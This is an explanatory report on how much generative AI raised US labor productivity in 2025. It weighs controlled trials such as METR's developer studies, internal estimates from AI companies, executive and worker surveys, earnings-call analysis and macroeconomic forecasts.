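The early experiments tested models far weaker than today's. Brynjolfsson carried out one of the best known with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14%. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 35%, and the most experienced hardly improved at all. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT cut the time needed for professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the results by 18%, according to Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*

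Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On work that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On work beyond the model's abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it.

The most quoted early result for programmers is a 55% speedup in a GitHub experiment where 95 developers built a simple web server. A later field experiment at three organizations found roughly half that gain, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). Field experiments like this one often count completed tasks or lines of code, which can rise without any real gain if AI writes longer code or people split a job into smaller parts.

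Newer research on customer service still finds that weaker workers gain most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform, in which an AI assistant helped agents reply faster. Weaker agents improved most in speed and customer ratings, while the best agents' ratings fell and they resolved fewer problems. The same tool could therefore help a company with many beginners much more than one full of experts.

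### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, designed its 2025 trial to avoid the problem with counting output. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

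The researchers estimated the effect of AI on the time each task took:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

They also adjusted for how difficult the developers expected each task to be, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That means developers produced about 16% less per hour.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. This is a reason to be cautious about company surveys, which also rely on people's own estimates.

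Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, perhaps because they had little left to learn from the AI. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the AI often lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up.

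Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners, new projects or later models. Still, the trial ran from February to June 2025, partly overlapping the two quarters that produced nearly all of that year's productivity growth. Results from sixteen developers cannot explain a national figure, but they show that people could use AI enthusiastically in 2025 without working faster.

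### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial:

| Developers | Trial | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced developers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
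| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 estimates show a speedup, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

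Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and nothing on the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI would save 18% of the time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The reanalysis uses the same tasks, so it cannot correct for the missing ones.

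Other recent research suggests that working faster with AI can cause problems later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites another study from this year, in which a faster start was followed by a lasting rise in code complexity. Developers who have to maintain complicated code they don't fully understand may lose some of the time they saved, and an experiment that ends when the task is finished won't measure that loss.

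The gains also depend on skill in using AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Those with the model did better on average, but the gains varied widely. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers out of the model and checking them. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained.

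### Gains inside AI companies

The companies that build AI agents are among their heaviest users. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. If even OpenAI's researchers made limited use of agents before 2026, agents are unlikely to explain much of US productivity growth in 2025.

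In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

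A success rate is not the same as a time saving. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour on instructions and checking, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Average time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |

The saving would be larger if a failed attempt were still useful, and smaller if the researcher did not notice the failure.

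OpenAI also asked its researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies each person produces about 1.7 times as much with agents as without them. The question was hypothetical, though, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speedup.

At Anthropic, employees merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated what this meant for researchers' total output. His simplest model is:

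increase in research output = (increase in code)^β

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the research output, because the rest of the job has not sped up. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a similar task when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers the 2.8 to about 2.1. Kwa also notes that AI leads people to write low-value code they would never have written by hand. His central estimate is about 2.5.

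Most of this increase also came after 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff reached this estimate after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025.

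METR had unusual access, so its assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's own survey, in which the median employee claimed to produce four times as much with AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate also describes how fast models improve, which depends on computing power and on how much each employee gets done.

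These workplaces are far from typical. Their employees are experts in AI, can try new models before release, and do much of their work in code, which a computer can often test. The employers also have enormous AI budgets. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, more than three times what the average American worker produces in a year. An insurer could not spend that much on each claims handler, even if the agents were equally good at handling claims.

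AI companies also employ too few people to raise national productivity much by themselves. According to Hazan, the economist Anton Korinek estimated in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,000 employees and Anthropic about 2,300. Together they equal about 0.004% of US workers.

### From a faster task to a working week

A person who finishes a task in 40% less time can do 67% more of it per hour, since 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.67. A worker's total output almost never rises by that much, because most jobs include many tasks that AI does not speed up.

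Programmers spend most of their time on work other than writing code, which limits how much faster coding can raise their output. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If AI doubled the speed of coding and changed nothing else, output would rise by 14% to 21%. Dubach also cites monitoring data on 250,000 developers, whose median coding time was 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. At that share, even instant coding would raise output by about 12%. Agents that can also test software or monitor experiments raise these limits because they speed up more of the job.

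Checking and correcting AI's work also takes time. In a 2026 study by the software company Workday, cited by Hazan, it used up 37% to 40% of the time that AI appeared to save. Programmers have good reason to check. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a popular coding benchmark.

Colleagues can cause delays too. A programmer who finishes in half the time may still wait two days for someone to review the code, and if everyone writes more code, reviewers have more to read. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a study of open-source projects in which an AI assistant led to more contributions but also more coordination.

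Some of the saved time does not go into work. In METR's first trial, developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI, and some said AI made the work easier. That may be good for them, but it does not increase output.

The following hypothetical example follows an office employee through a 40-hour week. AI can help with 10 of those hours and cuts the time for that work by 40% before checking:

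| Step | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Time saved on AI-assisted tasks (40% of 10 hours) | 4.0 |
| Checking and correcting (40% of the saving) | −1.6 |
| Waiting for colleagues | −0.6 |
| Longer breaks or a slower pace | −0.6 |
| **Extra time for useful work** | **1.2** |

In those 1.2 hours, the employee can do what used to take nearly 1.3 hours, because some of the work is now faster. Weekly output therefore rises by about 3%. If the employee left early instead and the employer still recorded 40 hours, output per recorded hour would not rise.

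The result depends most on how much of the job AI can help with. If it could help with 30 of the 40 hours, and the losses grew in proportion, the employee would gain 3.6 hours for useful work, and weekly output would rise by about 11%. So an agent that handles more kinds of work could raise productivity more than a chatbot that gets faster at the same few tasks.

The example leaves out the gains from better work, which can be worth more even if it takes just as long, and from running several agents at once. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The researchers used AI models to estimate those times, so the figures are rough. Doing that much in an eight-hour day would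 mean working more than three times as fast as without AI.

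## Do companies report higher productivity from AI?

Most companies do not yet report higher productivity from AI. In one survey, 91% of US firms said AI had not changed their sales per employee over the previous three years. In another, executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of 0.6%. Executives in both surveys expected larger gains from 2026 onward.

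### How many companies and workers use AI

A quarter of US workplaces use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than companies predicted six months earlier.

Fewer companies used AI in the period that Brynjolfsson wrote about. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of companies used it between December 2025 and May 2026. The share was about 9% in the middle of 2025, but part of the increase came from a change in the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business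 function, which adds companies that use AI for marketing or bookkeeping.

These figures give every firm equal weight, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers.

Workers at a company that uses AI may not use it themselves. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but no more than 17% in any other industry.

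In May, 65% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their own productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization worked. If the J-curve theory is right that the big gains come from reorganization, most workplaces had yet to make the changes that would produce them.

### A survey of executives in four countries

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They added questions about AI to existing business surveys, most of them run by central banks. The executives answer without pay, and survey staff verify their identities, which helps keep out the impostors found in many paid online surveys.

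The survey asked how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. Executives could answer no effect, a small rise or fall (up to 5%), or a large one (more than 5%). To calculate averages, the economists counted small effects as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%.

Across the four countries, 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity, and the average gain was 0.29% over the three years. In the US, 91% reported no effect and the average gain was 0.24%, or less than 0.1% a year. Yotzov and colleagues put the share of firms reporting no effect at "over 80%" in their original February abstract, then raised it to nine in ten in the March revision.

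Across the four countries, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. US executives expected 2.3%, or about 0.75% a year. The US figure is the relevant one here, since most of the firms in the four-country average are British or German. US employees expected only 0.9%.

These executives deserve some trust, because their forecasts of their own sales are informative. But the forecasts tend to be too extreme. In the UK data, a firm that expected its sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than another firm's saw them grow only about 5 points faster. What executives say about AI is also much harder to check, because nobody can observe what a company would have sold without AI.

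Executives may also know little about how their staff use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. But they see the company's sales figures, which employees often don't.

The survey found that 78% of US firms used AI, more than four times the Census Bureau's figure for the same period. Balsinde reports in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* that Nicholas Bloom, one of the survey's authors, argues the Census figure is too low because junior employees often fill in the form without knowing what the rest of the company does. The two surveys also count different things. Bloom and his co-authors weighted firms by employment, which by itself would raise the Census figure from 18% to 32%. They also gave executives a list of technologies, including robotics and machine learning, which probably reminded some of them of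 tools they would not otherwise have thought of as AI.

### The Atlanta Fed's survey of finance chiefs

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, at about the same time. The survey is a joint project of Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. It measured productivity in two ways. Executives first estimated how much AI had changed output per worker at their company. They also estimated its effects on revenue and on employment, which the economists combined:

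implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a company's revenue by 3% and left its headcount unchanged, for example, the implied gain is 3%. The two methods gave quite different averages:

| Average effect of AI on productivity | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

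The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and lower-skill services such as shops and restaurants. For 2026, executives in finance and in higher-skill services such as health care and consulting expected gains of more than 2%. Companies that had spent money on AI in 2025 had larger implied gains than the rest, ranging from 0.8% to 1.5% depending on the sector.

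These averages come from a minority of companies. For at least three quarters of them, the implied gain in 2025 was zero or less. Expected gains also vary with size. In a May revision of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues put the implied gain for 2026 at 1.6% for small companies and 2.4% for those with at least 500 employees. (The revision calls these medians, but they are almost certainly averages, since the median for all companies was zero.)

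Baslandze and colleagues think the direct estimates are higher because revenue takes time to reflect productivity gains. A company may work faster or improve its service this year and win more customers next year. In every sector, the direct estimate for 2025 was close to the implied gain that executives expected for 2026, which fits this explanation. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. If they overestimate what AI has done for them, as the developers in METR's first trial did, they may also overestimate next year's revenue.

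Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output. A company that uses AI to cut costs and then lowers its prices may produce more without earning more, so the implied gain would be too low. The implied gain could also be too high for the country as a whole. The gains were largest at companies that used AI to improve their products or reach customers, and some of those customers probably came from competitors. Winning customers from a competitor raises a company's revenue per employee but not the nation's.

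Most companies were spending very little on AI. The median small company expected to spend $357 per employee in 2026, far less than the value of the AI that OpenAI's median researcher was using in a single day by October. Most of the money went on subscriptions, services and training, and only about 15% of the implied productivity gain came from capital deepening. Capital accounts for a much larger share in the national data. The company and national findings can both be true because most companies rent AI from the few technology firms that own the data centers.

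### Why the two surveys disagree

The Atlanta Fed's survey shows larger gains in one year than *Firm Data on AI* shows in three:

| | *Firm Data on AI*, US firms | Atlanta Fed survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Past three years | Past 12 months |
| Measure | Sales per employee | Output per worker, with revenue and employment as separate questions |
| Smallest gain on offer | Anything up to 5% | 1% to 5% |
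| Largest gain on offer | Over 5%, counted as 7.5% | Over 10%, counted as 15% |
| Weighting | By employment | None in the main results |
| Average gain | 0.24% | 1.8% direct, 0.6% implied |

The wording of the question probably matters most. An executive whose staff write reports in half the time may well say that output per worker has risen, but sales per employee rise only if the company sells more or employs fewer people. When the Atlanta Fed's economists calculated the gain from revenue and employment instead, it was two thirds smaller.

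Weighting explains almost none of the difference. Baslandze and colleagues reweighted their 2025 results to match the mix of industries and company sizes in the US economy, and gave larger employers more weight. The direct estimate fell from 1.8% to 1.7%, and the implied gain stayed at 0.6%.

The samples could still differ in ways that weighting can't correct. The Atlanta Fed's survey included members of a finance executives' association, Nasdaq companies and Duke alumni, who may be more interested in AI than other executives of similar companies. It also asked about a list of possible benefits, such as faster decisions and happier customers, which may encourage people to look for gains.

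Other differences should have made the Atlanta Fed's figure lower than the other survey's. It covers a period one-third as long, and a company with a gain of half a percent would have had to choose "little to no change" in the Atlanta Fed's survey but could have reported a small rise in the other. Chance is not a good explanation either, because with 678 usable answers, the margin of error on the 0.6% is only about 0.2 points.

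Companies' answers based on sales and revenue are a better guide to national productivity than their estimates of time saved, because national productivity depends on what companies produce. Estimates of AI's effect based on those answers range from 0.1% a year to 0.6% in 2025.

### Earnings calls and profits

Public companies have good reason to tell investors about any gains from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examined about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. The transcripts cover 5,198 US companies from 2000 through 2025.

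The economists searched for every sentence with a word related to productivity, such as "efficiency", and kept the sentences on either side for context. They then used a small language model, Qwen3-3B, to classify each passage by whether it was really about the company's productivity, whether it involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future. This left about 911,000 sentences.

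The share of these sentences that mentioned AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to roughly 15% by the end of 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences were about future gains, compared with about three quarters of the others. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025, so executives did not talk more about results as they gained experience with AI.

At those rates, less than 1% of all productivity sentences in late 2025 described AI's past or present effects, while about 21% described past or present productivity without mentioning AI. The model may have misclassified some sentences, since "we are using AI to become more efficient" could refer to the present or the future. But executives were overwhelmingly positive about AI, so they probably would have mentioned large gains they had already made. The study also contrasts their optimism with the near-zero growth in utilization-adjusted TFP.

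Profits show a similar gap between use and results. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as a year earlier, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. Yet Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of organizations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% the year before. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

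The 37% figure doesn't measure how large the effect was, and "some" effect could be tiny. Profit also differs from productivity, since a company whose AI bills rise as fast as its output may become more productive without earning more.

### Could a few power users move the national figure?

Averages can hide a small group with enormous gains, such as the "power users" in Brynjolfsson's op-ed. If hours worked do not change, their effect on the country is:

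national productivity gain = share of output × gain in the group's output per hour

Gallup counts people who use AI, not what they produce. The table below therefore assumes that each heavy user produced 1.5 times as much as the average worker to begin with, because heavy use is most common in well-paid industries. The last column shows how much more they would have to produce per hour to raise national productivity by one percentage point:

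| Heavy users | Share of output | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of workers | 1.5% | 67% |
| 5% of workers | 7.5% | 13% |
| 16% of workers (Gallup's daily users) | 24% | 4% |

People who finish in hours what used to take weeks could still fall short of a 67% gain in total output if only part of their job speeds up that much. Doing three 40-hour weeks of work in six hours is 20 times as fast. But if that work made up only a fifth of the job, the person's total output would rise by 23%, and 1% of workers with such gains would add about 0.35 points to national productivity. For those workers to reach 67% and add a full point, agents would have to speed up about 42% of the job 20-fold, and the workers would have to fill the time they saved with equally valuable work.

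A small group of workers could raise the national productivity figure, but only if AI agents took over a large part of their jobs. Ordinary daily users of AI could have the same effect with productivity gains of 4%, well within the range that experiments have found for single tasks.

The executive surveys would probably understate a few very large successes, because they cap the gain counted for each company. Suppose companies with 2% of the country's workers and output had doubled their sales per employee. National productivity would rise by 2%. *Firm Data on AI* would count each company's gain as 7.5%, adding only 0.15 percentage points to its average. The Atlanta Fed's survey would add 0.3 points. Official productivity figures have no such cap, but they can't show which companies the growth came from.

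The gains also had to occur in 2025 to raise that year's growth rate. A group of power users that stays the same size and works at the same speed adds nothing to growth the next year. Heavy use of agents was still uncommon in 2025, even at OpenAI, so power users probably contributed little to that year's growth.

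## How much could AI have added to national productivity growth?

AI probably added between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points to US labor productivity growth in 2025. That is equal to a tenth to a third of the 0.9-point gap between the official growth rate of 2.3% and Brynjolfsson's ten-year average of 1.4%. Economists make estimates like these by multiplying the amount of work people do with AI by how much it saves them. Ten-year forecasts made this way differ by a factor of ten, mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI will do.

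### Hulten's theorem

The standard calculation uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of the economy's costs × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose businesses spend $5 of every $100 on reviewing documents, and AI cuts the cost of that work by 40%. They can now produce the same output for $98. If they spend the other $2 on producing more, output rises by about 2% with no extra labor or capital, so total factor productivity (TFP) also rises by about 2%.

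*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the fall in cost matters to this result, whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. The theorem assumes that markets are efficient, so that what businesses spend on a task reflects what it is worth. It is also an approximation that works best for small changes.

For AI, economists usually split the two terms into four:

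TFP gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × labor cost saving × labor share

The first two inputs give the share of the economy's work that people will do with AI, and the last two give the saving on that work. The calculation includes the labor share because a tool that saves an accountant's time does not make the office or the computer cheaper.

Labor productivity rises by more than TFP if companies add equipment as their output grows. When capital keeps pace with output, the gain in labor productivity is the TFP gain divided by the labor share. With a labor share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.6% becomes a labor productivity gain of 1%.

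### Two forecasts from one formula

Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this formula in a 2024 paper, later published as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into it. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
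| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |
| **TFP gain per year (points)** | **0.07** | **0.68** | **about 10** |

In Acemoglu's forecast, people use AI for 4.6% of the economy's work (20% × 23%) and save 14% of the cost of that work (27% × 53.5%). In Aghion and Bunel's forecast, people use AI for 30% of the work and save 23%. The forecasts differ much more in how much people use AI than in how much it saves them. Replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% with Aghion and Bunel's 30% raises his ten-year productivity gain from 0.66% to 4.3%.

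Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated whether language models could substantially reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from research based on the abilities that jobs require. That research measured exposed tasks as a share of all tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assumed their share of GDP would be similar.

The figures for tasks worth automating both come from one study of computer vision, software that interprets images. At the costs of the time, US companies could profitably automate 23% of the vision tasks that were technically suitable. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure for a ten-year forecast assumes AI won't get cheaper. The share would reach about 50% within ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fell by 50% a year.

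To estimate the labor saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of the writing experiment (40%) and the customer support study (14%). Aghion and Bunel added the GitHub programming experiment and used about 25% for customer support, because the gain there grew after the first month. Neither average is quite right, because the writing and programming results measure time saved, while the customer support result measures extra output per hour.

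Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which puts Acemoglu's forecast at the bottom of their range. They also calculate that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the effect of computers on US growth after 1995, and 1.3 points if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. They expect the boost from automating existing work to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

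Other forecasts mostly fall between the two. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labor productivity. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modeled 65 US industries separately and found that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London used investment in software and other intangibles to estimate a gain of up to 1 point a year in US labor productivity, according to MS2Discovery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is far more optimistic and projects economic growth of 10–20% a year, Balsinde reports.

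### How the inputs have changed since 2024

Acemoglu's estimate that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI now looks low for a forecast that runs into the 2030s. The study behind it assessed language models from 2023, before agents could complete tasks that take a person several hours. Korinek and colleagues use 20% only in the most cautious of their three scenarios for 2030, and 50% in the most extreme.

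Actual use is still much closer to Acemoglu's assumptions. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. For more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks. This makes Aghion and Bunel's average rate a poor guide to 2025, though it doesn't refute their forecast, which still had eight years to run. Official TFP growth was only 0.8% that year, so a contribution of 0.68 points from AI would have left almost nothing for other sources of growth.

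Better models have had a less certain effect on the saving per task. They can do more of the work, but people also give them harder tasks and have to check the results. Korinek and colleagues reviewed trials and evidence from leading companies, and chose savings for mid-2026 that fall between roughly Acemoglu's figure and a little below Aghion and Bunel's. The table below gives their inputs, with savings converted from logarithms to percentages:

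| | Mid-2026 | 2030, modest | 2030, substantial | 2030, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.25–0.4% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The economists report the TFP gains for 2030. Their formula, with their inputs and a labor share of 60%, gives the mid-2026 gain. If capital kept pace, that gain corresponds to a labor productivity gain of 0.4% to 0.6%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year from their 2024 starting point.

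These inputs imply that people did only 1.4% of the economy's work with AI in mid-2026. The economists call their 14% conservative because it gives half weight to work that AI only assists and leaves out tasks for which people seldom use AI. It also comes from data on Claude, one of several AI assistants. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and a cautious starting point does not obviously serve Anthropic's interests.

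### Estimates from the time workers save

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming took a more direct approach. In a national survey in November 2024, they asked people who had used generative AI at work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports an average saving of 5.4% of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4% of working hours.

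The economists fed these answers into a standard model of production, along with data on hours and wages, and estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1%. That implies people were 33% more productive in each hour they used it, which is in line with randomized experiments. The match is loose, though, because the survey could only place AI-assisted work between 1.3% and 5.4% of all hours. A 1.1% gain implies that people were 85% more productive per hour of use at the low end of that range, but only 20% more productive at the high end.

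*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) updated the estimate. Surveys from early 2025 showed that generative AI was saving 1.6% of all work hours, which implied a productivity gain of up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. By the middle of 2025, productivity had grown 1.9 percentage points more than it would have at its 2015–2019 pace, so AI could have accounted for about two thirds of the excess. The BLS has since raised its growth figure for 2024, which makes the excess larger and AI's possible share smaller.

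They also compared industries. In the 2024 survey, workers in information services saved the most time, 2.6% of work hours, and those in leisure and accommodation the least, 0.6%. In the 2025 update, an industry that saved one percentage point more time tended to have productivity growth 2.7 points faster relative to its earlier trend. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings accounted for only about a tenth of the differences between industries in that growth.

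Bick and colleagues warn that this correlation is not evidence of cause, because many things affect productivity. Saving 1% of working time can directly raise output per hour by only about 1%, so most of the 2.7 points must come from something else, such as reorganization that came with AI, or a tendency for industries where productivity growth was already speeding up to adopt AI sooner.

### What the survey implies for 2025

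The 1.1% and 1.3% are total gains since 2022, so they can't be compared directly with a year's growth. AI adds to growth only when people save more time than they did the year before. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives newer figures from the same survey:

| Share of workers or work hours | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
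| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points in a year and three quarters, or about 0.3 points a year. If people spent all the time they saved on equally productive work, AI added about that much to annual labor productivity growth. It may have added less in 2025, because savings were still 1.6% early that year and much of the increase may have come later.

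Taken literally, the survey suggests AI contributed more before 2025. If time savings rose from almost nothing when ChatGPT came out to 1.6% by the third quarter of 2024, they added nearly a full point a year to potential productivity growth. That would explain much of the strong growth of 2023 and 2024. But only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, so many people must have been using it on their own. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of them may have kept the saved time for themselves without telling their employers, which would make their jobs more pleasant but not raise output.

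Company surveys support this explanation. US executives estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by only 0.24% over three years, a small fraction of the time that workers said they had saved. The two surveys cover different people and questions, but they are easiest to reconcile if most of the saved time had not yet turned into sales. Workers may also overestimate their savings, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. But a question about hours doesn't measure the gains of workers who use AI to do better work in the same time.

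### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic published a much larger estimate. The company calculated that the AI models of the time could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years, and TFP growth by about 1.1 points. It had Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with Claude. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by 80%.

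The researchers then weighted each task by its share of an occupation's working time and by that occupation's share of national wages. They assigned no gain to tasks missing from the sample. Software developers accounted for 19% of the total estimated gain.

The result depends on the whole economy adopting AI within ten years and on models staying as good as they were in 2025. Anthropic calls it an exercise, not a prediction. It also doesn't estimate AI's contribution in 2025, when adoption was far from universal.

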